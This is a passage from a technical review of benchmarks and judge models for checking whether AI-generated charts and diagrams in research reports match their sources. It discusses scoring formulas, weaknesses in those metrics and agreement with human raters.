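Yue and colleagues tested their own method, FECA, with an audit that rewards what they designed FECA to do. It copies values directly from the sources it retrieves and drops charts for which it can't find suitable evidence. The audit may still be sound, but a comparison by people who built none of the systems would be stronger evidence.

The systems that the researchers ran themselves, including FECA and TVIR-Agent, used GPT-4.1, while OpenAI's and Perplexity's used their own models and search tools. The difference in models therefore can't explain FECA's large lead over TVIR-Agent, but it complicates the comparison with the commercial systems. Most of the research systems were initially given two search rounds, but FECA could go through up to four rounds of searching and revising for each planned chart, so some of its lead may come from the extra searching.

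The auditor can also make mistakes. If GPT-5.4 misreads a bar, it will look for the wrong number and may record a correct value as missing. Charts with printed values are easier to read, so the style of a system's charts could affect its score. Yue and colleagues point out that a value that matches its source can still be false if the source is outdated or biased.

### Counting contradictions

TVIR-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in June 2026 along with TVIR-Agent, also compares charts with their sources, but it scores them very differently. It has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and each calls for visuals with a specific purpose in the analysis. GPT-5.2 serves as the judge. Three of the benchmark's scores, all from 0 to 100, are particularly relevant here:

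- *Figure quality* covers looks. For pictures, it combines resolution, shape, sharpness and contrast, with a penalty for near-duplicates. For charts, the judge answers ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether any labels overlap.
- *Figure-context integration* averages three ratings: how relevant the visual is to the passage, how well the text introduces and discusses it, and how much it conveys that words couldn't easily convey.
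- *Chart-source consistency* depends on how many contradictions the judge finds between a chart and its cited sources.

The last three rows of the table show TVIR-Agent with different language models. A ninth system, Gemini Deep Research, has no scores here because it wrote reports without visuals.

| System | Figure quality | Figure-context integration | Chart-source consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
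| Grok 4.1 DeepSearch | 80.4 | 46.8 | 5.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with search | 90.2 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 73.6 | 63.4 | 8.4 |
| Genspark Deep Research | 92.9 | 59.0 | 40.3 |
| Manus 1.6 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| TVIR-Agent (Qwen3-Max) | 91.7 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| TVIR-Agent (GLM-4.7) | 84.6 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| TVIR-Agent (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 87.2 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

The scores fit the conclusion by Ma and colleagues that current systems often favour decorative visuals. Every commercial system scored lower on context and on sources than on figure quality. Genspark had the highest figure quality of all, but scored far lower on the other two measures.

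Still, the support is indirect, because no score counts decorative visuals. The gap between the columns partly reflects how the benchmark calculates them, since avoiding overlapping labels is easier than earning a 9 out of 10 for conveying something that words can't. The rating closest to contribution is also only a third of the integration score, so a low result could mean that the text never mentions a useful chart. The commercial systems also had instructions to illustrate their reports richly, which may have led them to add pictures they would otherwise have left out.

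Comparing two systems with the same language model is more informative. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, TVIR-Agent scored 23 points higher on context than Claude with ordinary search, and 10 points higher on sources, but 3 points lower on figure quality. The model was capable of better-grounded visuals than it usually produced, and the way the agent divided up the work seems to have brought them out. (The developers designed both the agent and the benchmark, so the agent may suit this scoring particularly well.)

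#### When a chart has no source

Does a missing source count the same as a contradiction in TVIR-Bench? It counts for more. A chart starts with 10 points and loses one for each contradiction, but never falls below 1. With $n$ contradictions, its score out of 100 is

$$10 \times \max(10 - n,\; 1)$$

A chart without a usable cited source gets 0, so it scores worse than a chart with nine contradictions. A report with no charts also gets 0.

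The rule for individual values is much more lenient. The judge's instructions limit it to finding contradictions and exclude "missing or insufficient evidence." If a chart cites a usable source, a value that does not appear in that source therefore carries no penalty.

The invented monthly chart scores 0 if it has no citation. If it cites the grid company's annual report, it can score 100, because the report has only yearly figures and nothing in it contradicts the monthly values. The six-country chart could also score 100, because the one number that contradicts it is not in the source it cites. The same chart fails the value audit by Yue and colleagues, with a verified-correct rate of 58%.

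This difference could be large in practice. In that audit, TVIR-Agent's charts had about six values each, and their own sources contradicted 11% of those values, or about 0.7 per chart. If its judge flagged the same values, the TVIR-Bench formula would give the charts with usable sources an average of about 93, even though the sources confirmed only 32% of the values.

Perplexity's score of 8.35 probably mainly reflects missing charts or missing sources, rather than charts that contradict their sources. Any chart with a usable source gets at least 10, so an average below 10 must include zeros, and most of the scores are probably zeros. The score is not comparable with the 58.6% of values that Yue and colleagues verified for a Perplexity system, especially since they used Perplexity's API and Ma and colleagues used its website.

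A developer who optimized for chart-source consistency would have a strong reason to attach some source to every chart, but little reason to make sure the source contained the chart's values. Counting unsupported values separately would fix this and let readers tell an undocumented chart from a wrong one.

### Matching the topic and supporting the claim

Images other than charts also need auditing. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and agents on 140 tasks, each of which combines a question with one or more images and requires a report with citations. Part of the scoring, called MOSAIC, finds the statements in the report that refer to an image and checks whether the image matches them.

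MOSAIC first sorts the visuals by type, because a photograph and a bar chart need different tests. It distinguishes photos, diagrams, data charts and "OCR charts" (OCR is software that reads text in images). It then combines up to four measures:

- *Topical match* is how well the image and the statement agree in overall meaning.
- *Claim support* is whether the image supports the specific statement.
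- *Data accuracy* is whether the report interprets the data in the image correctly.
- *Freedom from hallucination*, which applies only to diagrams, falls as the judge finds more hallucinated content.

| Type of visual | How MOSAIC weights the measures |
|---|---|
| Photo | 50% topical match, 50% claim support |
| Data chart or OCR chart | 90% data accuracy, 10% claim support |
| Diagram | 50% claim support, 50% freedom from hallucination |

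MOSAIC multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 for formatting and integration into the text.

Like VQAScore, claim support uses the probability that a vision-language model answers yes:

$$\text{claim support} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose the wind-farm picture appears with the statement "Wind supplied 40% of the country's electricity in 2025". The topic matches well, say 0.9, but a photograph of turbines can't establish a national percentage, so claim support might be 0.1. The photo then scores 0.5 before the formatting factor. If the caption were "White turbines on a green hill" instead, claim support might rise to 0.9, which would raise the score before the formatting factor to 0.9.

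The weights for charts are harder to justify because data accuracy makes up 90% of the score, so a chart could get 0.9 even if it doesn't support the report's claims. The two measures overlap, so this may be rare. But a report can state a chart's values correctly and still draw a conclusion they don't support, such as that wind power grew because of a new subsidy.

#### Uneven coverage behind the scores

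The current results combine tests from December 2025 with tests of three newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, from April 2026. They therefore don't cover the latest systems. The table shows a selection, with scores from 0 to 100:

| System | Topical match | Data accuracy | Claim support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 83.5 | 31.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 50.8 | 87.8 | 21.2 |
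| GPT-5 mini | 33.9 | 94.2 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6 | 69.2 | 12.6 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.5 | 90.0 | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.0 | 90.0 | 9.5 |

Every system shown scored low on claim support, and lower than it did on topical match. The gap was widest for Kimi K2, whose images often suited the topic but rarely supported the statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall score in the benchmark, got less than a third of the available points for claim support.

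The number of tasks behind these averages varies widely. OpenAI o3-mini and Kimi K2 both scored 90.0 for data accuracy, but o3-mini's score comes from 6 tasks and Kimi K2's from 45. If one task dropped from full marks to zero, o3-mini's average would fall by almost 17 points and Kimi K2's by about 2. Neither model could see the images that came with the tasks, so their high scores don't show that they can read charts they are given.

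Coverage is uneven because each average includes only the tasks for which that measure applied and the researchers had a score. A system that rarely uses charts can get a high score for data accuracy from a few easy ones. The averages for topical match and claim support can also cover different images, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how often a system chooses pictures that suit the topic but don't support the claim. Technical failures can also lower the average for claim support, since MOSAIC records a zero if the request fails or the model's answer isn't a recognizable yes or no.

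Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully reconciled the published averages with their records of individual runs. Small differences between two systems are unreliable, but the general pattern of low claim support is probably reliable because it appears across so many systems.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave nearly the same MOSAIC scores when it scored the same reports five times. The reliability coefficients were 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 means that differences between reports explain all the variation in scores. Scores this consistent can still be wrong. The whole evaluation takes about 35 model calls per report, half of them for MOSAIC, and costs around $0.36, which an editor could afford for every report.

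#### Images supplied as evidence

A system can also misread the images it receives. The benchmark tests this separately by comparing the report with a written description of the task's images. One task supplied a table of Japan's population, a graph of unemployment and a graph of assets and output, in that order. Qwen3-VL's report described the first image as unemployment, the second as assets and output, and the third as population. The report covered all three topics, so a check for the required topics could have passed it, but it matched each one to the wrong image.

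The judge gives each report a pass or a fail on this test. GPT-5.4 had the highest published score, 52.5 out of 100. These verdicts are much less stable than the MOSAIC scores. When the judge assessed the same Gemini reports repeatedly, two verdicts on the same report agreed only 73% of the time on average, so a single verdict is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a report.

#### Values that escape both checks

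MOSAIC compares statements only with images, so the invented monthly chart could receive a full score if the text describes it correctly. Another part of the benchmark compares claims in the text with the web pages they cite, but its measure of how many key claims have support excludes claims that depend on images. Both checks can therefore miss a number that appears only in a chart, so an auditor would need to read it off the chart and look for its source.

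## Checking a diagram against the method it depicts

A chart mostly shows numbers, and an auditor can look for each one in a source. A diagram of how something works uses boxes, labels and arrows, and its source is usually a written description. To check the diagram, the auditor has to work out from the description which parts exist and what passes between them, then compare that with what the picture shows.

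An invented company processes paper forms like this:

> A scanner copies each form, and a text reader turns the copy into text. A checker compares the text with the customer database and sends doubtful cases to a clerk.

A correct diagram has five boxes and four arrows:

- scanner → text reader
- text reader → checker
- customer database → checker
- checker → clerk

Suppose a generated diagram has two mistakes. The arrow between the database and the checker points the wrong way, which would mean that the company writes unchecked text into its customer records instead of reading from them. The checker also has an arrow to a sixth box, a "fraud detector", which the description doesn't mention. The diagram could still have neat icons, readable labels and a sensible layout. Reversing the arrow changes only a few pixels, so an overall similarity score would hardly change.

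Models that read diagrams can also misread an arrow's direction. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on UML, a standard notation for the parts of a software system. On average, the models identified the relation correctly 74.1% of the time when the arrow pointed the way general knowledge suggests, but only 46.4% of the time when it pointed the other way. Most of the drop came from eight open models, and the published averages imply a drop of only about five points for the other two. In the example, a weak judge might read the database as feeding the checker because that is how such systems normally work.

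### Comparing with a human-drawn diagram

Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBanana*, presented a system that draws diagrams for research papers, along with a benchmark for testing it. The benchmark has 292 diagrams from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. A system receives the description of the method, about 3,000 words on average, and the caption. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, then compares the result with the authors' own diagram on four criteria:

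- *Faithfulness*: the parts and the flow match the description, within the scope that the caption sets.
- *Conciseness*: the diagram shows the core of the method without clutter.
- *Readability*: a reader can make out the text and trace the arrows.
- *Aesthetics*: the diagram looks professional, regardless of its content.

The judge has four possible verdicts for each criterion. The generated diagram gets 100 points if it is better, 0 if the human-drawn one is better, and 50 if both are good or both are bad. A system could therefore get a faithfulness score of 50 if its diagrams and the human-drawn ones are all faithful, or if they are all unfaithful.

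Faithfulness and readability determine the overall winner. If both are tied, or each diagram wins one, conciseness and aesthetics determine it instead.

| System | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Readability | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBanana with Nano Banana Pro | 45.8 | 80.7 | 51.4 | 72.1 | 60.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro alone | 43.0 | 43.5 | 38.5 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| PaperBanana with GPT-Image-1.5 | 16.0 | 65.0 | 33.0 | 56.0 | 19.0 |
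| GPT-Image-1.5 alone | 4.5 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 11.5 |

With Nano Banana Pro, PaperBanana's diagrams scored higher overall than the human-drawn ones but were slightly less faithful. The system raised the image generator's conciseness score by 37 points but its faithfulness score by only 3. Adding the style-polishing component raised conciseness by 17.5 points and lowered faithfulness by 8.5. Three rounds of automatic criticism then raised faithfulness above where it was before polishing.

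Two researchers scored 50 of the generated diagrams to test the judge. Kendall's tau between their verdicts and the judge's was 0.43 for faithfulness and between 0.41 and 0.57 for the other criteria. Zhu and colleagues describe these correlations as strong, but correlations of this size allow many disagreements about individual diagrams. The most common failures Zhu and colleagues found were redundant connections and arrows that started or ended at the wrong box, and PaperBanana's own critic often missed these errors.

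### Fifty questions for each paper

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SciFig*, also built both a drawing system and a way to score it. The scoring method, SciFig-Eval, covers 435 papers from 15 AI conferences held in 2023. One of its four parts applies question-based checking to diagrams:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the description of the method and the authors' figure, and writes 50 yes-or-no questions with expected answers. Five questions cover each of ten topics, such as named components, the order of stages and the connections between modules.
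2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL answer the questions from the generated figure alone.
3. The score is the average share of expected answers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The SciFig system scored 7.5, PaperBanana 7.1 and Nano Banana Pro 7.0. The authors' own figures scored only 6.4.

That last number is hard to explain. Claude is instructed to base the expected answers on the authors' figure, so this figure should score close to 10. Huang and colleagues suggest that real figures often leave out fine details for simplicity. But if a detail is missing from the figure, the expected answer should be "no", and the figure shouldn't lose a point. Either Claude took some of the answers from the text instead, or the other models misread the figures. So the 7.5 isn't evidence that SciFig's diagrams are more correct than the authors' own, since they may just include more details from the text.

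The lowest score, Qwen-Image's 2.2, suggests that at least three-quarters of the expected answers are "yes", as they are in all the published examples. If half were "no", even a blank image would get about half of the questions right. With mostly "yes" answers expected, the score would mainly measure what a figure includes.

The questions seem to work well for comparing whole systems. The researchers had 60 people make 10,000 comparisons between pairs of figures. The rank correlation between the question score and the human ranking is 0.93 across the seven systems in the published ranking and the authors' own figures. Good design is a much poorer guide. Paper2Poster, a poster-making system that the researchers adapted for diagrams, scored 9.2 out of 10 on automatic measures of contrast, spacing and typography, slightly above the authors' figures. But it scored 2.3 on the questions, and people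 ranked it last.

### Checking against a specification

SciDraw-Bench, the June 2026 benchmark in *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026), uses a written specification for each of its 32 tasks instead of a human-drawn diagram, because many different drawings can be correct. The specification lists the labels, components and relations a correct figure must have, the conventions of the field, and things that must not appear. For example, a task on cell signalling might require "PTEN inhibits PIP3", so an arrow that means activation would be wrong.

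Software reads the labels from the image and compares them with the list. The benchmark supports ordinary OCR, but the published test used a vision-language model to transcribe the text. The score for labels is

$$\text{text fidelity} = 0.7 \times \text{recall} + 0.3 \times (1 - \text{character error rate})$$

where recall is the share of required labels that the software finds, and the error rate covers only those labels. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Gemini, then decide whether each required component and relation is present, including the direction of the relation. They also rate structure and adherence to conventions.

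So far, Chen has published results for only eight tasks and three systems, with two images per task:

| Score | SciDraw AI | Qwen-Image | Ideogram v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Components and relations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Structure | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Conventions | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Overall | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Labels were the best system's weakest point, but the label score is also lenient, accepting any label with fewer than 30% of its characters wrong. One task requires both PIP2 and PIP3, which are different molecules whose names differ in only one of four characters. A diagram that labelled both "PIP2" would get full recall and lose less than 0.01 through the error rate.

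The results for meaning are preliminary. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.63, and Chen has not yet compared them with human ratings. Chen also warns that the near-perfect scores may mean the rating scales can't distinguish between strong systems. SciDraw AI, a commercial platform for scientific illustration, shares its name with the benchmark and was not compared with any strong commercial image model.

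### The reversed arrow and the fraud detector

The three procedures would treat the faulty forms diagram differently:

| Check | Reversed arrow | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBanana's faithfulness verdict | Fails, if the judge notices the direction | Fails, and the extra label makes it easier to notice |
| SciFig-Eval's 50 questions | Loses a point only if a question covers the direction | Probably passes |
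| SciDraw-Bench's label score | Passes | Passes |
| SciDraw-Bench's judges | Fails one relation, if they notice the direction | May be noticed, but the formula counts only required items |

PaperBanana has the strictest rules. An invented module or a reversed flow is enough to fail a diagram, however good the rest is. In SciFig-Eval, a question such as "Does an arrow lead from the customer database to the checker?" would expose the reversal, but "Is the database connected to the checker?" would not. Even if a question catches the reversal, the diagram loses only one answer in 50, or 0.2 points out of 10. Like other question lists, SciFig-Eval's usually doesn't cover an invented detail like the fraud detector.

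If the SciDraw-Bench specification listed the five components and four relations, eight of the nine items would still be correct despite the reversed arrow. The error would lower the overall score by about 0.03, plus whatever the judges deduct for structure. A specification could also include "no other modules", which would give the judges a reason to deduct points for the fraud detector.

#### When "both are good" is the default

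PaperBanana's instructions make "both are good" the judge's default verdict for readability. The judge should choose a winner only if one diagram has a serious fault, such as illegible text or untraceable arrows. The instructions label no default for faithfulness, but the judge should also answer "both are good" whenever both diagrams keep the core logic and contain no invented content.

Defaulting to a tie stops the judge from picking winners over trivial differences in layout, but it also pulls scores towards 50. If the judge called 80% of the pairs ties, the best possible system could score only 60, and the worst would still get 40.

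The overall verdict depends on whether the judge detects the reversed arrow. If it does, the human-drawn diagram wins on faithfulness, ties on readability, and wins overall. The default helps here, because a pleasant layout can't cancel out the error. If the judge misses both the arrow and the fraud detector, the diagrams also tie on faithfulness. Conciseness and aesthetics then decide the result, and the wrong diagram can win because it looks better. This probably happened in some of the real comparisons, since PaperBanana scored 60.2 overall but below 50 on faithfulness and barely above 50 on readability.

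It would help to report the two kinds of tie separately and to make the judge list every arrow, with its start and end, before it can call both diagrams good.

#### Comparing the arrows directly

Some researchers turn diagrams into lists of parts and connections and compare the lists. *DiagramEval* (2025) matches the labelled parts of a generated diagram with those of a reference and compares the paths that connect them. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026) recovers a graph from the finished image. It found that the image generator SDXL drew plausible-looking diagrams with almost no recoverable structure.

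The faulty forms diagram has five arrows, three of them correct, and the reference has four. Comparing the two gives a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/4 for the arrows. For the boxes, precision is 5/6 and recall is 5/5. The extra fraud detector lowers precision, but a check against a list of required items would miss it. When the diagram is an image, a model still has to read the arrows, and it may make the same mistakes as a judge. The reference can also be too strict, because two correct diagrams may divide a method into different boxes.

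### Pixels or code

An image generator produces only pixels. A language model can instead write code that draws the diagram, for example in SVG, a text format that describes shapes, lines and labels. A person or program can then reverse one arrow without changing anything else. Arrows are also easier to find in code, although SVG may give only a line's coordinates, so software still has to work out which boxes the line connects.

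In September 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Figures as Programs*, tested this approach with a system called FigTree. It works in four steps:

1. A model lists what the diagram should show, using only content that the paper supports.
2. Other models split the diagram into regions, and split those again until each needs only a short piece of SVG.
3. Whichever model joins two regions also draws the arrows between them, because it knows where both ends are.
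4. A critic inspects the code and the rendered picture together and names the exact element to repair.

The researchers compared FigTree with other systems on PaperBanana's 292 cases. They also used a separate rubric, scored from 1 to 10, in which *hallucination control* covers invented content and *topology* covers the connections.

| System | Output | Faithfulness | Readability | Overall | Hallucination control | Topology |
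|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigTree | Code | 46.2 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| One-step SVG | Code | 30.8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Crafter | Pixels | 37.7 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| PaperBanana | Pixels | 31.5 | 44.9 | 36.0 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Pixels | 25.3 | 37.3 | 22.6 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Pixels | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

FigTree did best on most measures, but writing diagrams as code was not enough on its own. The one-step version, in which the same language model wrote the whole diagram at once, was about as faithful as PaperBanana, but its diagrams were nearly unreadable. In a test on a smaller sample, removing the list of supported content cut FigTree's content score from 8.5 to 5.0, although the output was still SVG. Code makes a wrong arrow easier to find and fix, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing components.

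The results for GPT-Image-2 are a reason to treat the measurements with caution. It scored only 1.4 out of 100 overall in the comparison with human-drawn diagrams, but it came second on the rubric average, with 8.3 out of 10, and first on connections. This may be partly because missing or refused images counted as losses in the comparison, but they can't explain the whole gap, since at least two in five of its images won or tied on aesthetics. Nearly every rubric score also equals a whole number divided by 20, 21 or 22, which suggests that the judge scored only about 20 diagrams per system, not all 292.

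PaperBanana's overall score also fell from 60.2 in its developers' study to 36.0 here, with the same cases and image generator. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a gap across 292 cases, so the setups must have differed, possibly in the judge. Scores from separate studies are therefore not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

The case for code is stronger when someone has to revise a diagram. Liu and colleagues put defects into a good figure and had a model request corrections over eight rounds, for both an SVG version and a pixel version. The SVG version improved steadily and ended up better than the pixel version. An image generator has to redraw the picture for each correction, which can change parts that were already right.

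SciFig combines the two approaches. It produces a file that people can edit in ordinary diagram software, but an image generator draws the more elaborate components. Huang and colleagues show two failures, a graph with a missing node and a wrong formula. Both errors were inside generated components, and the surrounding layout was correct. SciFig's automatic feedback was good at fixing overlaps and alignment but less reliable at checking what a component meant.

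### Borrowing from published diagrams

PaperBanana gives its planning model ten diagrams from other papers as examples. *DiagramBank* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection of 57,100 diagrams from 26,751 accepted AI papers. It includes captions and, for 91% of the diagrams, the paragraphs that discuss them. In a blind check of 500 items, weighted to represent the whole collection, about 94% were actual diagrams.

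The researchers ran the PaperBanana system on its 292 cases with different sets of examples. The overall score was 3.8 without examples, 4.6 with PaperBanana's original set and 7.9 with DiagramBank. These scores are far below 60.2 because the study used other models to plan, draw and judge, so only the differences between them matter. Four people also compared 20 pairs of diagrams made with and without DiagramBank examples. At least three of the four preferred the version with examples in 14 pairs, and the version without them in one.

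The evidence is mixed on whether examples make a diagram more accurate or only better organized. With DiagramBank, faithfulness rose from 6.7 to 10.1. But in a test by Zhu and colleagues without the stylist or critic, faithfulness was slightly higher without examples (41.9 compared with 39.2), while the other three criteria improved with them. Randomly chosen examples worked almost as well overall as relevant ones, which suggests that the planning model mostly learns how a good diagram looks. A diagram from another paper can show how to draw a database but not which way data flows in the method being depicted.

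### A withdrawn paper

On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published an article on the stem cells that produce sperm, and the publisher retracted it three days later. The notice, *Retraction* (2024), refers to concerns about the article's AI-generated figures and concludes that the article did not meet the journal's standards of rigour.

*Frontiers社、AIによって生成された図を掲載した論文記事を撤回*, from Japan's National Diet Library, summarizes a fuller statement from the publisher. Readers had objected to figures made with the image generator Midjourney. One reviewer had also questioned the figures before publication and asked for changes, but the authors did not make them, and the journal published the article anyway. The publisher said it was investigating why the review process had failed.

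## What human judges see and miss

Comparing an automatic judge with people is useful only if the people can detect the faults that matter. Whether they can depends on who they are, what they see and what the researchers ask them.

### Choices in a human study

People can score each document on a scale, in a *rating* study, or choose the better of two, in a *paired comparison*. If one person gives two reports 4 and 3 out of 5 and a stricter person gives them 3 and 2, they disagree about both scores but agree about which report is better. Paired comparison removes the effect of such differences in strictness, but its results, such as OpenING's win rates, don't show whether the winner is good enough.

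When paired comparisons allow ties, judges can also disagree about whether to call one. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of text answers, and the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the pairs that the other five judged differently, the disagreement was between a tie and a definite choice. When two people both chose a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

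The choice of raters can matter even more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. One judge model's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at only 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had written it.

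Expertise may not explain the difference. The experts rated everything twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. In the first round, it was lower than the crowdworkers' agreement (0.49).

Some visuals clearly need expert judges. Many lay people, for example, would probably accept the first-aid picture with the rescuer's fists on the breastbone.

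Raters who can't open the grid company's annual report, or don't have enough time to search it, can't discover that the monthly wind chart is invented. Their accuracy ratings then mostly measure how plausible the chart looks.

Raters also shouldn't know whether a person or an AI system made a visual. *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 95 people who study, make or use scientific visualizations. They saw 15 changes to a picture of a teapot, such as different lighting or an added feature, and rated how acceptable each would be if a human made it and then if an AI system did. The pictures were identical, but the average rating was lower for AI for all 15 changes. Everyone rated the human version first, so the direct contrast may have widened the gap.

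### How an evaluator can seem to beat people

Two benchmarks for illustrated research reports found that their evaluators agreed with human judgement more often than people agreed with one another:

| | MMDeepResearch-Bench | TVIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 69.8% | 74.2% |
| Full evaluator's agreement with people | 73.5% | 78.4% |
| Plain judge model's agreement with people | 61.2% | Not tested |
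| Full evaluator: correlation of system averages | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Plain judge model: correlation of system averages | 0.930 | Not tested |

For MMDeepResearch-Bench, Huang and colleagues had 12 people from their own group compare pairs of reports, and three people judged each pair. The image checks seem to help the evaluator, since its agreement with these judges fell to 70.1% without MOSAIC and to 68.0% without the test of how a report uses the images it receives. For TVIR-Bench, Ma and colleagues recruited 20 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise, and three of them evaluated each report.

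These figures don't show that the evaluators are better judges than people. The human figure compares one person with another, while the evaluator figure compares an evaluator with the combined judgement of three people, which is more reliable than any one person's.

Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each person independently picks it with probability $p$. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

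$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The majority of three people is right with probability

$$m = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

An evaluator that is right exactly as often as one person agrees with that majority with probability

$$pm + (1-p)(1-m)$$

If each person and the evaluator have the same probability $p = 0.8$ of being correct, two people agree 68% of the time, but the evaluator agrees with the majority 74% of the time. The evaluator looks six points better than the people, although it is no more accurate than any of them.

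Based on the published human figures, this model predicts that an evaluator as good as one person would score about 76% on MMDeepResearch-Bench and 80% on TVIR-Bench. Both real evaluators scored about two points lower. Such small differences mean little, because the model ignores ties and assumes that people make independent mistakes. A fairer test would compare each person with a majority of other people.

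The 69.8% human figure for MMDeepResearch-Bench is also hard to check, because Huang and colleagues no longer have the individual votes and can't reconstruct how they calculated it or treated ties. In a later pilot, two people from outside the group compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which systems had written them. They agreed on 13 pairs, and one of the benchmark's authors settled the other seven. The evaluator matched only 40% of the final verdicts, compared with about a third expected from guessing among the three possible answers. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to rely on the evaluator for a single pair.

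People may agree more when the question is narrower. In another small check, two people assessed 48 of MOSAIC's judgements about images, and their agreement was 0.89 on weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. All 13 images that MOSAIC classified as supporting a claim got the highest human rating. The check didn't measure how many supporting images MOSAIC missed.

### Why system averages say little about one document

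The plain judge disagreed with the human majority on almost four pairs in ten, but its average scores for whole systems still correlated with people's at 0.93. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel out when scores are averaged.

Suppose one system's reports score an average of 5 points higher than another's, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The better system's report will get the higher score about 59% of the time on a single topic, but over 100 topics, the better system will have the higher average about 99% of the time.

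In TVIR-Bench, the evaluator also agreed with people more closely about systems than about individual reports. Their rankings of eight systems differed only in the order of two neighbouring systems (rank correlation 0.976), but they disagreed about more than one in five pairs of individual reports.

Agreement also depends on how close the two items in a pair are. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for systems that create 3D scenes and objects, compared judge models' choices with the majority choice of three people. The best judge model agreed with the majority on 83% of all 147 pairs, but on only 69% of the 70 pairs whose items had similar automatic scores. These figures imply about 96% agreement on the other pairs. A study can therefore get a high agreement rate by including many pairs with an obvious winner.

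This may be why the TVIR-Bench evaluator agreed with people more often about visuals (81.1%) than about text (70.0%). The systems' average scores ranged from 46 to 79 for visuals but only from 59 to 72 for text, so the visuals were probably easier to compare. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the evaluator is better at judging visuals.

### A 23-point gap that people barely noticed

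In the value audit by Yue and colleagues, FECA had a verified-correct rate 23 points higher than OpenAI Deep Research's. The researchers also asked three graduate-student volunteers to compare FECA's reports with those of three other systems on 20 randomly chosen topics. The volunteers saw the reports anonymized and in random order, and a majority vote decided the result for each topic.

The table shows how many topics FECA won, tied and lost. The second column gives its lead in the audit.

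| FECA compared with | Lead in verified-correct rate | Numerical fidelity | Visual integration | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal DeepResearcher | 76 points | 18 / 1 / 1 | 13 / 3 / 4 | 9 / 4 / 7 |
| TVIR-Agent | 49 points | 15 / 2 / 3 | 10 / 5 / 5 | 9 / 5 / 6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 23 points | 7 / 8 / 5 | 11 / 3 / 6 | 12 / 2 / 6 |

On numerical fidelity, FECA won 35% of its comparisons with OpenAI's system, tied 40% and lost 25%. The large gap in the audit almost disappeared in these comparisons.

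The sample may be too small to show a difference. Excluding ties, FECA won 7 of 12 topics, and a fair coin would produce at least that many wins 39% of the time. But the result is also compatible with a large real advantage, because the 95% confidence interval for FECA's share of the wins runs from about 28% to 85%.

The volunteers did detect the larger gaps with the same number of topics. A difference of 23 points may be too small to notice without checking individual values. Yue and colleagues don't report whether the volunteers opened the sources or how often they agreed with one another. A tie could therefore mean either that both reports were equally faithful or that the volunteers couldn't tell which was more faithful.

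The audit and the volunteers may also have measured different things. The audit measured the share of plotted values that could be confirmed, while the volunteers judged whole reports. An average FECA report has about 180 plotted values, of which about 25 would be unconfirmed at the audited rate. A report by OpenAI's system has about 11, of which only four would be unconfirmed. Someone who counted unconfirmed values could reasonably prefer the OpenAI report. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because TVIR-Agent's reports would have only about 12 unconfirmed values and still lost clearly.

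FECA beat Multimodal DeepResearcher 18 to 1 on fidelity but only 9 to 7 on overall quality. Against OpenAI's system, it was nearly even on fidelity but won 12 to 6 overall. The numbers are small, but fidelity seems to have had little influence on which report the volunteers preferred. A study that measures only overall preference could therefore miss even a very large difference in evidence support.

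### Judges that agree with each other

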